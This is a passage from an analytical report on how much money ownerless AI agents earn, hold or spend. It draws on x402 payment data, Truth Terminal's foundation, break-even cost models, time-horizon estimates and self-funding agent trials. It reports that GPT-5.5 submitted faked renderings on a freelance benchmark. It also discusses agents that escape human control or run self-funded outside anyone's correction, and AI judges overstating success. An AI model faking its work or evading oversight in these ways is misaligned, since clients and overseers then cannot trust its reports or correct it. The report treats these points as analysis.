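| Unattributed | The recipient is outside any cluster the payer belongs to | 15.0% | 29.1% |

Three wallets made 27.1 million of the fictitious payments. In November 2025, they paid almost nobody but themselves. All three stopped making payments within two seconds of each other.

The internal and unattributed payments total $20.3 million, or 45.9 per cent of the value, which is the most that could be genuine. Only $187,861, or 0.4 per cent, can be shown to have gone from unconnected payers to services listed in Coinbase's public catalogue. The true amount of independent trade lies between these figures, which differ by a factor of about a hundred.

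The internal payments are the most debatable group. A platform that keeps wallets for its customers' agents may fund them all from one treasury, so payments classed as internal could reflect real demand. Ling and colleagues accept this, but compare such payments to entries in a payment processor's own ledger, which nobody counts as sales. If every cluster identified by shared funding alone is treated as genuine, fictitious and internal payments fall from 85 to 72 per cent of the payment count.

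The $187,861 is also too low, because some real sellers surely operate outside the catalogue. Ling and colleagues used human annotators' labels to train a model that classified the unattributed payers by their behaviour. It classified 88 per cent of them as resembling manufactured traffic, but the annotators may have mistaken ordinary automation for manufactured traffic.

Wallets that paid catalogued services typically followed a strong daily rhythm, while those making fictitious payments were active at a nearly constant rate around the clock. People were therefore probably prompting much of the activity that looks most genuine. An ownerless agent would have no need to slow down at night, though it could show the same rhythm if its customers were human.

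### Why the published totals differ

Hodge found 198.9 million payments totaling $52.7 million on the Base, Solana and Polygon blockchains between May 2025 and September 2026. Ling and colleagues' totals for Base and Solana add up to $53.2 million, so the two analyses roughly agree on the unfiltered amount.

Visa, working with the analytics firm Artemis, reports a much smaller total of $15.0 million in 109.6 million payments through April 2026. This excludes activity that Artemis identified as tests or wash trading, in which an operator trades with itself. The average payment works out to 14 cents, although Visa describes it as a fraction of a cent. That description may fit the median instead. Bitquery's *The x402 protocol moved $2.6 billion last month* (2026) puts the median on Base at 0.6 cents in August.

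Sandmark's *Polygon Just Overtook Base in the Race for Real AI-Agent Payments* (2026), also using Artemis data, reports a larger total of $96.2 million between October 2025 and July 2026, or $59.8 million after filtering. Polygon's volume in June and July was $41 million, close to the whole gap between this total and Hodge's. Hodge covers Polygon too, so TRM Labs probably doesn't include the facilitators that relayed most of this money.

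Sandmark treats the Polygon surge as mostly real economic activity. The chain handled roughly 236,000 payments a day in July. At one cent each, these would have totalled about $73,000 for the month, but Artemis recorded $29 million, so nearly all the money must have come from much larger payments. Bitquery found that in August a single Polygon contract named Orderbook, which it describes as a trading venue, received $87.4 million through signed authorisations, with a median payment of $21.66. Deposits at a venue like this seem to explain the surge better than agents buying data.

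Filters can also classify the same traffic differently. Four Pillars, a crypto research firm, examined 2.1 million payments on Polygon from the second half of January 2026. Artemis counted about 2.2 million real payments there in the same period. Thirty new wallets made 92 per cent of the payments in Four Pillars' sample, nearly all for one cent and to the same address. That address belongs to a platform that sells data to agents, so the payments could have been real purchases, a load test or an attempt to inflate the count. Bitquery found that the address was still receiving one-cent payments in August.

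Estimates of agent payments in the same 30 days differ widely by data source, as Levine shows in *The honest number behind AI agent payments*. Bloomberg reported $24 million, citing the protocol's own website, while blockchain records showed about $3 million, and $1.6 million remained after Artemis's filtering.

Bitquery's headline figure of $2.6 billion for August is the loosest of these measures of agent commerce, because it covers every signed authorisation of this type on five blockchains, whether or not a known x402 facilitator was involved. A single contract for moving USDC between blockchains accounted for 88 per cent of the total, so the figure mostly counts people and firms transferring their own money.

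### How much of the money comes from AI agents

Hodge tried to separate agents from other software. Removing self-payments, bulk flows from one or two payers, and sellers with fewer than ten buyers left $25.6 million. Hodge then applied a permissive test and a strict one to the payers.

The permissive test counted any payer whose payments went through a facilitator, averaged less than a dollar and varied in size. The strict test also required that the pattern last for months and that the payer either appear in an ERC-8004 registry or have paid more than one seller. Payers who passed the permissive test accounted for 7.5 per cent of the total paid, or about $1.9 million, and those who passed the strict test accounted for 0.6 per cent, or about $154,000.

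Even the permissive test could miss real agents. As Hodge acknowledges, an agent that buys the same report at the same price every morning would fail it. The test can also mistake a script for an agent, since a script that calls services at different prices would pass. Neither test checks whether an agent has an owner, so a company's research assistant could easily pass both.

The newest figures show many small payments that add up to little money. Cryptopolitan (2026) reports 8.7 million x402 transfers in the week of 17 August, the highest weekly count of the year, worth $367,950 in total. In *What is the latest verifiable floor for x402 settlement activity?* (2026), x402intel could trace only $32,900 on Base to catalogued sellers in the 30 days to 12 October, while a third party reported about $1.24 million for facilitators.

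*AI agents are on a shopping spree* (Grigera Naón, 2026) cites the analytics company Chainalysis, which counted more than 138 million payments on Base by the third quarter of 2026, more than 87 per cent of them for less than ten cents. This total is hard to reconcile with the other counts, since Ling and colleagues had already counted 136.7 million by late June and Bitquery counted 9.7 million signed payments on Base in August alone. Chainalysis presumably uses a narrower definition.

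Chainalysis also found that about 90 per cent of qualifying active wallets received another deposit within 30 days, up from roughly 71 per cent a year earlier. This pattern fits owners topping up their agents' accounts, though a deposit could in theory be income from an agent's own customers. Grigera Naón describes developers as giving their agents an allowance, which would make the typical x402 agent a sponsored one with a principal.

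x402 data are also better at measuring what agents spend than what they earn, because many of the sellers are ordinary companies. Levine's examples include Firecrawl, which sells web scraping at a cent per query, and Freepik, which sells image generation. When an agent pays one of these firms, the money goes to people.

An agent could sell through x402 too, but few sellers of any kind earn much. Ling and colleagues found that the 25,163 listings for Base in Coinbase's catalogue used only 811 payment addresses. Of these, 624 had ever received a payment, and their median lifetime revenue was $3.96. Bitquery found that the median recipient of signed payments on Base in August received $2.50 that month. Fewer than 6 per cent of July's sellers received anything in August, although about three quarters of those with at least ten payments in July did.

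### Why the value of agent tokens isn't agents' wealth

The market value of a crypto token connected to AI agents can be much larger than any of these payment flows. *Where AI meets blockchain* (Wu, 2026), an analysis from Cambridge Judge Business School, puts the market value of VIRTUAL, the token of the agent platform Virtuals, at $500 million to $800 million, and that of OLAS at $10 million. VIRTUAL is worth roughly ten times the total x402 payments that Hodge found.

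Market value is the token's price multiplied by the number of tokens. It measures what investors' holdings would be worth at the latest price, and those investors are people and companies. If VIRTUAL doubled in price, an agent on the platform would be no richer unless it held some of the tokens itself.

The price also reflects expectations about the platform more than its agents' income. In the related business of renting out AI computing, token payouts can far exceed sales. Wu shows that Chutes, the leading part of the Bittensor network, pays its computing providers 20 to 40 times as much in tokens as it earns from customers.

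Even tokens in an agent's own wallet can be worth less than their market value. An agent that holds a large share of a thinly traded meme coin can't sell it all at the quoted price, because the sale would push the price down.

### Who controls Truth Terminal's wallet

Truth Terminal is the most famous case of an AI that became rich on paper. The New Zealand artist and researcher Andy Ayrey created the chatbot in 2024, and its posts helped popularise a meme coin called GOAT. The investor Marc Andreessen gave it $50,000 in bitcoin. According to the article *Truth Terminal*, withdrawing this money required approval from both Ayrey and a group called the Truth Terminal council.

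Ayrey never gave Truth Terminal sole control of its crypto. In a post reproduced in ChainCatcher's *Truth Terminal Founder*, he said he managed the wallet himself and would transfer it to a trust or similar legal entity. In early 2025 he set up a foundation to hold the wallets and the bot's intellectual property. Coinlive quotes him describing the arrangement as a kind of guardianship, meant to eventually make the bot independent. According to dev.ua, the foundation is a non-profit called the Truth Collective, which is to manage the assets until AIs can legally own property.

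The foundation legally holds the money, but in practice people decide what happens to it. ChainCatcher's *Truth Terminal established a foundation and completed off-exchange trading of FARTCOIN* reports that Ayrey and a financial committee agreed to sell some of the bot's FARTCOIN, another meme coin, in January 2025. They accepted an anonymous private offer and made the buyer promise not to resell in a way that would move the market. They then spent part of the proceeds on more GOAT.

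Ayrey also influenced what the bot wrote. In the Collective Intelligence Project's interview *Andy Ayrey on Truth Terminal, Agentic AI, and Data Commons*, he says he picks among branches of its output and steers it towards new ones. He still has plans for its autonomy, and *An AI became a crypto millionaire* (2025) reports that he was continuing to build the foundation that October.

Truth Terminal therefore isn't ownerless, even if nobody takes a profit, because the foundation that holds its wallets is a human organisation and the people around it can direct how the bot's money is used. Since the best-known candidate clearly fails the test, claims that less famous agents are ownerless deserve considerable suspicion.

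### What agents hold

No one seems to have published a measurement of the balances in wallets that agents control. A wallet's balance is easy to look up, but it is hard to tell whether an agent controls the wallet.

The closest data on what agents themselves hold come from Yu and colleagues, who studied 11 agent projects on Solana, including Truth Terminal. They calculated profits and losses from the daily balances of the projects' treasuries. But a treasury belongs to the project, and the team behind the project may control it.

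Doshi estimates that agents manage about $69.8 million on blockchains, which is the only overall figure available. Managed money includes money that belongs to customers, so most of the total probably has an owner. If all of it were ownerless, it would equal about 1.3 parts in ten million of the world's personal wealth.

Payment wallets also seem to hold little money, and most seem to be used for spending rather than saving. Ling and colleagues found that a funder had supplied lnpay's 337 wallets with $40 or $50 each. According to Chainalysis, the median new wallet made its first payment 18 minutes after its first deposit by the third quarter of 2026, compared with 73 days in late 2025.

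### An upper bound on the share of economic activity

The payment data do allow a rough ceiling on the ownerless share of world output. Assume that every x402 payment TRM Labs measured came from an ownerless agent, and that the whole amount was value added. Hodge's $52.7 million covers about 16 months, so with world output at $128 trillion a year the share is

$$\frac{\$52.7\text{ million}\times\frac{12}{16}}{\$128\text{ trillion}}=\frac{\$39.5\text{ million}}{\$128\text{ trillion}}\approx 3\times10^{-7}$$

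or about three parts in ten million. Other choices of what to count move the result a long way:

| What is counted | Yearly rate | Parts per billion of world output |
|---|---|---|
| Payments that passed the strict test of Hodge | $0.12 million | 0.9 |
| Payments that passed the permissive test | $1.4 million | 11 |
| All x402 payments TRM Labs measured | $39.5 million | 310 |
| July 2026 volume in Sandmark, times twelve | $394 million | 3,100 |
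| August 2026 signed payments in Bitquery without the bridge, times twelve | $3.8 billion | 30,000 |
| All August 2026 signed payments, times twelve | $31 billion | 240,000 |

The most reasonable upper bound for x402 is 310 parts per billion. The rows below that figure include large sums that probably came from traders and from people moving their own money between blockchains. Even the last row, which is far too generous, is only 0.024 per cent of world output.

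Ownerless agents' share of x402 activity is almost certainly far below the ceiling. Most of the payments were circular or came from ordinary software, nearly all the paying agents had owners, and a payment is larger than the value the agent adds. If ownerless agents made 1 per cent of the payments that passed the permissive test, in line with the generous assumption used to count them, they would have spent about $14,000 a year.

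### What the bound leaves out

The calculation gives an upper limit only for payments that TRM Labs could see, and agents can pay in many other ways. Visa mentions a rival protocol from the payment companies Stripe and Tempo that handled about $25,000 in its first few weeks. Agents also book flights and buy goods with their users' cards. These purchases could soon far exceed x402 payments, but they don't add to the ownerless share because the users are the agents' principals.

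Other blockchains add many payments but perhaps not much money. Agents made 8 million payments on the XRP Ledger in a single month, according to *AI Agents Made 8 Million Payments on the XRP Ledger* (Daodu, 2026). But in July, when the ledger had recorded 1.43 million agent transactions, merchants had received only 4,463 XRP, according to *x402 Protocol Fuels 1.4M AI Agent Transactions on Ripple XRPL* (Francis, 2026). That is about 0.003 XRP per transaction.

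The platforms' own claims are much larger. In *Virtuals Protocol's $479M AGDP*, Noda discusses the platform's claim that its agents had generated $479 million in "agentic GDP", a figure that describes value transacted rather than value added. Even if the full amount were one year's output from ownerless agents, it would be less than four parts per million of world output.

Trading profits are a more serious gap. An agent can trade tokens on an exchange without using x402, and a successful one could accumulate far more than an agent selling data for a cent at a time. Most of its gains would be other traders' losses, so they would raise its share of capital but barely affect its share of output.

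Crime has a similar effect, since an agent that steals or extorts money takes wealth from someone else without producing anything. An agent without a principal may also have fewer legitimate ways to earn. The payment totals don't set an upper limit on these sums. But to reach even one part per million of world output, hidden ownerless agents would need to produce $128 million a year in value added. To reach one part per million of personal wealth, they would need to hold about $518 million.

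## What an agent must earn to pay for its own computing

Most agents in the payment records seem to spend money somebody gave them. An agent without a sponsor has to earn at least what it costs to run. That may be only about $200 a week with a cheap model, but winning customers and delivering work they accept is much harder. On the best current figures, an agent would have roughly a 9 per cent chance of setting up a small business in one try, and that estimate rests on several generous assumptions.

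### The break-even condition

Qu and colleagues' condition for a self-funded agent is that expected revenue covers five kinds of cost:

$$\text{expected revenue}\;\geq\;\text{inference}+\text{tools}+\text{servers}+\text{fees}+\text{failed attempts}$$

Each term is a total for the same period, such as a week. The server term includes storage, the fees are for blockchain transactions, and the last term is the work wasted on failed attempts.

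The agent that published more than 2,000 blog posts in a week earned about $200, or about ten cents a post. Its costs are unknown, but suppose it ran around the clock on one of two models. The cheaper one is MiniMax M2.5, an open-weight model that can cost about $1 an hour to run in some configurations, according to Qu and colleagues. The other is Claude Fable 5, Anthropic's leading public model in mid-2026. In a benchmark described below, testers gave it up to $150 and 24 hours for each job, or $6.25 an hour if it used both in full.

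| Cost for one week | MiniMax M2.5 | Claude Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Inference, 168 hours | $168 | $1,050 |
| Tools and server (assumed) | $15 | $15 |
| Blockchain fees | under $1 | under $1 |
| Failed attempts (assumed to be a tenth of inference) | $17 | $105 |
| Total | about $200 | about $1,170 |

The agent just about breaks even on the cheap model and loses nearly $1,000 a week on the expensive one. A frontier model is worth buying only if its better work brings in about six times as much, which is unlikely for blog posts but possible for skilled work.

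The hourly prices are rough. Qu and colleagues warn that agent frameworks such as OpenClaw can use many tokens, the units of text that inference providers bill for, so the same model can cost far more in one set-up than in another. Paying the bill has become easier because OpenRouter, which resells access to many models, accepts cryptocurrency, so an agent with only a wallet can buy inference there.

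### What agents can earn from freelance work

The Remote Labor Index (RLI) comes closest to measuring what agents could earn from skilled work. The Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI built it from 240 real projects by freelancers on the platform Upwork, in 23 fields that include 3D modelling, architecture, video and data analysis. Human reviewers compare each agent's work with a professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's version. The automation rate is the share of the agent's work that passes.

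When the RLI came out in October 2025, the best agent, Manus, had a rate of 2.5 per cent. The July 2026 results were much better, as 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), a report in the Chinese technology press, shows. The projects were worth a little over $144,000 in total, or about $600 each, so the rates can be turned into expected revenue:

| Model | Automation rate | Expected revenue per project | Spending limit per project |
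|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | $38 | $50 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | $50 | $50 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 16.1% | $97 | $150 |

If each model spent its whole budget, Opus 4.8 would break even and the other two would lose money. Fable 5's test covered only 218 of the 240 projects because US export controls interrupted it. Counting the missing 22 as failures lowers the model's success rate to 14.6 per cent.

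The revenue column assumes that the agents did as well on expensive projects as on cheap ones. It also leaves out the platform's commission and the cost of finding clients, and an agent would soon lose its clients if they rejected 84 per cent of its work. On the other hand, an agent that spent less than the limit would do better, and it could also choose its jobs. If Fable 5 could double its success rate by taking only the kinds of work it is good at, its expected revenue would be $193 per project, and it would make a profit even if it spent the full $150.

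Newer models have come out since July, but they still fall short of professional standards on some real work. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) tested models on tasks that Epoch AI's staff regularly do, such as graphic design and planning research. The best two, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65 per cent of the available marks. A month later, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of six models met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee. Work that earns two-thirds of the marks can be useful to a colleague who finishes it, but a client who ordered finished work may well refuse to pay.

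### Why failures make long tasks so expensive

An agent that fails at a task must still pay for the computing it used, and it usually has to start again. On long tasks, this matters more than the price of inference. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, measures reliability by a model's time horizon, the length of task at which its success rate falls to 50 per cent. METR estimates how long each task takes a skilled person, then finds the horizon by fitting a curve to the model's success rates. The horizon describes how difficult the tasks are, not how long the agent runs. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

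In 2025 the philosopher Toby Ord suggested that METR's data fit a constant hazard rate, meaning that an agent is as likely to fail in the tenth hour of a task as in the first. If *T* is the time horizon and *t* the length of the task in human hours, the chance of success is

$$P(t)=2^{-t/T}$$

An agent with a one-hour horizon then completes a two-hour task 25 per cent of the time and a four-hour task about 6 per cent of the time.

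Gus Hamilton later reanalysed the data and found that a Weibull curve fits about as well. This curve, which engineers use for the lifetimes of machine parts, has an extra shape parameter, κ:

$$P(t)=\exp\!\left[-\left(\frac{t}{\lambda}\right)^{\kappa}\right]=2^{-(t/T)^{\kappa}},\qquad \lambda=\frac{T}{(\ln 2)^{1/\kappa}}$$

This is the constant-hazard formula when κ equals 1. If κ is below 1, the risk of failure falls as the task goes on, so an agent that survives the early stages is more likely to finish. Hamilton estimated κ at about 0.6 to 0.9 for the leading models and 0.37 for people. Ord has said Hamilton is probably right.

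If tries are independent, an agent needs $1/P(t)$ of them on average to succeed once. With computing that costs *c* per human hour of work, the expected cost of one success is

$$c\,t\,\times\,2^{(t/T)^{\kappa}}$$

A person's cost rises in proportion to the task's length, *t*. The agent's cost has a second factor that also grows with *t*, so the person is cheaper for all tasks above some length.

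The assumptions in a February 2026 cost model are that an agent takes 80 steps per human hour of work at 22 cents a step, which makes *c* $17.60, and that a skilled person costs $150 an hour. The model uses a time horizon of five hours and, in its Weibull version, a κ of 0.7.

| Task length | Computing cost per success, constant hazard | Computing cost per success, Weibull | Cost of a person |
|---|---|---|---|
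| 8 hours | $427 | $369 | $1,200 |
| 24 hours | $11,767 | $3,375 | $3,600 |
| 40 hours | $180,000 | $13,744 | $6,000 |
| 80 hours | $92 million | $176,000 | $12,000 |

The choice of curve hardly affects the cost at 8 hours, but it changes the cost by a factor of about 500 at 80 hours. Few test tasks are that long, so there is little data for choosing between the two curves at that length.

A longer horizon reduces computing costs more than cheaper inference does. Halving the price of inference halves every figure in the two computing columns, while raising the horizon from 5 hours to 27 cuts the cost of an 80-hour task under the Weibull model from $176,000 to about $6,200.

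### Who checks the work

These costs assume that somebody can tell a success from a failure. In most skilled work, that means paying a person to look. The cost model assumes that a review takes a fifth as long as the task would take a person, so each human hour of work costs $30 to check and only $17.60 to compute. As every failed attempt needs checking too, the agent beats a person only while

$$2^{(t/T)^{\kappa}}<\frac{1}{\,c/w+r\,}$$

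where *w* is the person's hourly cost and *r* is the review time as a fraction of the task. With the figures above, an agent is cheaper than a person on tasks up to about twice its horizon. If checking is free, as it nearly is for code that comes with a good set of tests, the limit rises to five times the horizon.

An ownerless agent has no principal to review its work. It could hire a person to do this, or use a second AI model, which is much cheaper but less reliable. The cost model assumes a checker that would catch 90 per cent of failures if its mistakes were unrelated to the agent's. Because similar models tend to miss the same errors, the cost model halves this to 45 per cent. If half of the agent's attempts succeed, the checker then passes 77.5 per cent of all attempts, and 64 per cent of the work the agent delivers is good.

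The RLI found that AI judges overstated the success rate of Opus 4.8 by a factor of about 2.5 and that of GPT-5.5 by nearly 3. For Opus 4.8, the AI judges must have passed about 21 projects in every 100, while people accepted 8. The judges still rejected roughly four in five of the bad projects, which is much better than the cost model assumes. But bad projects were so common that most of the ones they passed were unacceptable, so a checker is least useful to an agent that usually fails.

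Fable 5's 16.1 per cent already includes the benefit of a second agent that checked its work. Playing a demanding client, this agent opened the files, compared them with the brief and sent the work back until it accepted the result or the money ran out. 新智元 also describes a 3D-modelling project for which GPT-5.5 submitted faked renderings, which a reviewer could detect only by opening the model and inspecting its geometry.

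### The estimate of $2–3 million a year

In the cost model, an established agent with an AI checker could earn $2–3 million a year. This assumes that the agent has a 40-hour time horizon and charges $6,000 for each job that would take a person 40 hours. Each delivery costs the agent $1,003 and brings an average profit of $3,923. With about nine regular clients, the agent would make a profit of $237,000 a month, or $2.8 million a year.

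Dividing the monthly profit by the profit per delivery gives about 60 deliveries a month. Each client would have to order nearly seven week-long projects every month from a supplier whose work is bad about a third of the time. In the cost model, an agent takes one or two days to do a 40-hour job, so 60 deliveries a month would need three to five copies running constantly.

The profit figure also depends on clients paying for about half of the bad work, presumably because they don't notice the flaws. If they paid for none of it, the profit per delivery would fall to about $2,900. Inference is another problem, because the cost model elsewhere projects a cost of 50 cents per step once time horizons reach 40 hours. At that price a delivery costs about $2,300, and the profit falls to about $2,600 even if clients still pay for half of the bad work.

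The agent would still cover its costs after all of these corrections. The price of $6,000 is a more serious weakness. It equals $150 an hour, which is what a skilled employee costs a company. The projects in the RLI paid an average of $600 for 28.9 hours of work, or about $21 an hour. At that rate, a 40-hour job pays $830, and the agent would lose about $320 on each delivery. It would need about $30 an hour to break even, again assuming that clients pay for half of the bad work. With a model that costs two cents a step, a delivery would cost about $90, but cheap models usually have shorter horizons and would fail more often.

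An established agent's profit therefore depends mostly on whether it can charge professional rates and make millions, or only freelance rates and lose money. An anonymous seller with no references would probably start near the bottom of that range.

### Updating the time horizon

An agent has to set up a business before it can have regular clients. The cost model treats this as a single plan that would take a person 160 hours, covering a web presence, a way to take payment and a supply of clients. An agent with a five-hour horizon had about a 0.04 per cent chance of completing it. The model projected that horizons would double every seven months and reach 40 hours in November 2027, when the chance would be 16 per cent.

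Its starting point was out of date almost immediately. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reported in early March that METR had measured about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, against about five for Opus 4.5, released two and a half months earlier. The new estimate was very uncertain, with a 95 per cent interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) put the best public models at up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks, with a doubling time of about 3.6 months.

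With a 27-hour horizon and κ still at 0.7, the chance that a 160-hour plan succeeds is

$$P(160)=2^{-(160/27)^{0.7}}=2^{-3.47}\approx 0.09$$

and the chance of at least one success in ten independent tries is

$$1-(1-0.09)^{10}\approx 0.61$$

A horizon of *H* hours should arrive $3.6\times\log_2(H/27)$ months after November 2026, if the trend holds. The dates move forward by seven months to a year and a half:

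| Chance of completing a 160-hour plan | Horizon needed | Original date | Updated date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 hours | July 2027 | December 2026 |
| 16% | 40 hours | November 2027 | January 2027 |
| 25% | 59 hours | March 2028 | March 2027 |
| 50% | 160 hours | January 2029 | August 2027 |

The 9 per cent figure is sensitive to the shape of the curve. It would be 13 per cent with κ at 0.6, 3 per cent with κ at 0.9, and under 2 per cent with a constant hazard rate. Hamilton saw no sign that κ improves as models get larger, but his sample was small.

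The horizon could also be wrong. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time never changed by more than 10 per cent. But a systematic error as large as the differences between individual people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. If the same error applied to the 27-hour figure, the true horizon could be from 12 to 62 hours, and the chance of completing the plan from 1 to 26 per cent. The dates would move by only about four months, since a factor of 2.3 is little more than one doubling.

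Extrapolating from 27 hours to 160 adds another uncertainty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that difficulty for AI hardly rises between tasks of 2 and 30 minutes but climbs steadily at longer lengths. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier for AI models than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. The best models passed the 30-minute mark some time ago, so the easier range can't explain their recent progress. But the finding shows that the time a task takes a person is an uneven measure of its difficulty for AI, and that relationship could change again at lengths few tests have reached.

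A slowdown in AI investment would delay all the forecast dates. In the cost model, a slowdown has a 40 to 50 per cent chance of happening by the end of 2027 and is expected to lengthen the doubling time to between 14 and 24 months. At 14 months, the 50 per cent mark would move from August 2027 to November 2029.

### Ten tries may not be much better than one

The 61 per cent figure assumes that each try is independent, which METR's data contradict. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that GPT-5, which has a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, attempted tasks of similar length several times each. It always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If the tries had been independent, ten of them would have given the model a 99.9 per cent chance of succeeding at least once on any of these tasks, but extra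 tries did not help with the third that it always failed.

Something similar probably applies to businesses. Suppose that a third of possible business plans are within an agent's reach, with a 27 per cent chance of success on each try, and that the others never succeed. The average is still 9 per cent, but ten tries at one randomly chosen plan produce at least one success only 32 per cent of the time. If the agent can either always carry out a given plan or never do so, ten tries are no better than one. Trying ten different businesses would help, unless they all fail for the same reason, such as the agent's inability to persuade anyone to hire it.

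Ten full attempts at a 160-hour plan would also use about $28,000 of computing, or about $2,800 each, at $17.60 per human hour. An agent that gives up early on bad attempts would spend less, but still far more than the $40 or $50 that one operator put in each of its payment wallets. The $50,000 in bitcoin that Marc Andreessen gave Truth Terminal would have covered all ten attempts. An agent trying to fund itself therefore needs a sponsor or a windfall until it succeeds.

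### Software tasks are a poor stand-in for a business

METR's tasks are mostly software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with clear instructions and results that a program can score. METR describes them as much cleaner than real paid work, and found that agents did worse on messier tasks and when people judged their work as a whole. Setting up a business is messy because the agent has to decide what to sell and how to persuade strangers to buy it, and it may wait weeks to learn whether either decision was right.

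Even the newest models still have weak judgement. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reports that METR asked models to design evaluations its own researchers could use. METR's staff judged none of the results good enough. The best attempt, by Claude Opus 5.5, was rated "borderline above the bar". Faisal also notes that most of the human completion times in METR's new task set are estimates rather than measurements.

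The gap between tests and real work may be very large. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared time horizons extrapolated from METR's chart with OpenAI and Google's published data on their staff's use of AI. At an 80 per cent success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. Faisal puts the internal figures at about 16 and 9 minutes, respectively.

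A 33-fold gap equals about five doublings, or 18 months at the current pace. If the gap applied to running a business and stayed the same size, the 50 per cent date would move from August 2027 to early 2029, almost exactly the date the cost model originally gave. Naam argues that the gap is growing, which would make the date later still. However, real research tasks at an AI laboratory may be harder than running a small online business, for which nobody has measured a time horizon.

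Other evidence suggests that the cost model is too pessimistic about the 160-hour plan. METR counts something as one long task only if it can't easily be split into independent pieces. Building a website and setting up a way to take payment are separate jobs, and an agent can usually see whether each has worked. In the cost model, each part of a split plan begins with the high early risk of failure, but this makes the plan less likely to succeed only if every part has to work the first time. With a 27-hour horizon, an agent that can spot and redo failed parts would spend about $4,600 on computing for ten 16-hour parts, compared with about $31,000 for repeating the whole plan until it works. Finding clients is the part least suited to this approach, because the agent can't learn what it did wrong from a lack of replies.

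The link between length and failure is also weaker in freelance work than in software. In the RLI, success rates did not fall as projects got longer, and the kind of work mattered more. The formula may therefore underestimate an agent's chances on a long job of a kind it does well, and overestimate them on a short job that requires, for example, good visual judgment.

A developer who wants to release an ownerless agent can avoid the set-up problem by building the website, opening the accounts and finding the first clients before giving up access. The agent would then only have to keep an existing business going, which is still difficult but doesn't require a 160-hour plan at the start. The 9 per cent figure is therefore more relevant to agents that escape or start from nothing than to those that people release on purpose.

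### Competition from agents with owners

The cost model compares the agent's costs with a person's, but an ownerless agent would mostly compete with other agents. With a 27-hour horizon, a company using the same AI model could complete a 40-hour job for about $4,700, including retries and human checks. If several companies did this, clients would have little reason to pay anyone $6,000.

How low the price can go depends on whether a person has to check the work. Where one does, an ownerless agent that skips human checks spends only about $1,750 on computing per good result, and it could undercut the companies if clients were willing to sort the good work from the bad. Halving the price of inference would halve the agent's costs but cut the companies' by less than a fifth, because they spend mostly on people. For software that comes with good tests, nobody needs to pay for human checks, so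 competition could push the price towards $1,750 for everyone.

An ownerless agent would probably be among the weaker competitors. It buys inference at retail prices, while a large company can negotiate a discount or run its own chips. Clients can't sue it, so they may expect a lower price. An owned agent can also survive a bad month if its owner covers the loss.

An agent can stay in business by earning just enough to cover its costs, so competition could leave many agents with almost nothing to save. Agents are most likely to last if their costs are very low, such as one that runs on a cheap open-weight model and needs only $200 a week, or if they work in a niche too small for a company to bother with.

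## Trials in which agents had to pay their own way

Several projects have given AI agents a small sum of money and left them to earn whatever else they needed. None has published accounts showing that an agent covered its costs for months by selling goods or services to strangers. One agent built up more than $100,000, but the money came from people speculating on its meme coin. AI agents have reportedly run office vending machines at a profit, though a company supplied the machines and helped restock them.

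The table compares the best-documented agents from five trials.

| Trial | Starting money | Who paid | What the agents could sell | Running time | Result | Who could stop them |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automaton: one agent, Fortune Cat | Not reported | Unclear | Articles, software services | 230 hours | $7.61 left, income not reported | Conway, its computing supplier |
| Build or Die: the eight biggest spenders | $15 each | Their owners | Data and text services, from one cent a call | 37 days | Earned about $1 in total | Their owners and the platform |
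| Spore.fun: the original agent | Not reported | Buyers of its meme coin | Its meme coin | Nearly five months | $114,072 in its wallet | The developers |
| OpenLife: Sami | $600 | The researchers | Software, essays, a book | 85 days | Earned $55 | The researchers |
| Andon Market: a shop | $100,000 | Andon Labs | Gifts, books, snacks | Five months | Balance down by $40,000 | Andon Labs |

### Automaton

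Automaton, an open-source agent that appeared in February 2026, must pay for its own computing. According to Conway, the project behind it, an Automaton creates its own Ethereum wallet when it first starts, uses the wallet to sign up for computing, and then follows a "genesis prompt" its creator wrote. A background process keeps checking the balance. Bankless' *Autonomy vs. Guardrails* explains that the agent economises when the balance runs low and stops when it reaches zero.

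Conway also sells servers and inference, accepting payment in stablecoins and requiring no account or proof of identity. If this works, an agent no longer needs a person to open accounts for it. Bankless noted at the time that nobody had verified the service worked at any meaningful scale. Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin objected to the whole approach because it leaves people with fewer chances to correct what an agent does.

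Nobody seems to have published how many Automatons ran or how many broke even. *Surviving as an AI Agent*, an article by an agent called Fortune Cat published under the name Tiphis, is the most detailed account. After more than 230 hours, Fortune Cat had $7.61 in credits. It said its main source of revenue was writing articles for tips, but it didn't report its income or starting balance, so the $7.61 could be left over from money someone gave it.

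Fortune Cat had also launched 371 worker agents, none of which were still running when it wrote. They were short-lived helpers for particular tasks, so they don't count as 371 failed businesses.

### Build or Die

Build or Die is a commercial platform with a similar rule and much better records. An owner pays a deposit and chooses a goal, and the platform deducts inference costs, server costs and blockchain fees from the deposit. The agent can sell services through x402. When the deposit reaches zero, the owner has 24 hours to top it up before the platform permanently shuts down the agent's server.

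In April 2026, the eight public agents with the highest spending had used $51.73 between them in 37 days, according to build or die's *AI Agents as On-Chain Micro-Startups* (2026). Most of them sold data on blockchains, token prices or crypto news. The platform didn't list their revenue, but their deposits suggest what it was. Each deposit was $15 plus an odd amount of up to 31 cents, and where the platform also published a call count, the two nearly match:

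| Agent | Calls at one cent | Deposit above $15 |
|---|---|---|
| Bridge tracker | 32 | 31 cents |
| Contract reader | 20 | 20 cents |
| Price feed | 19 | 19 cents |

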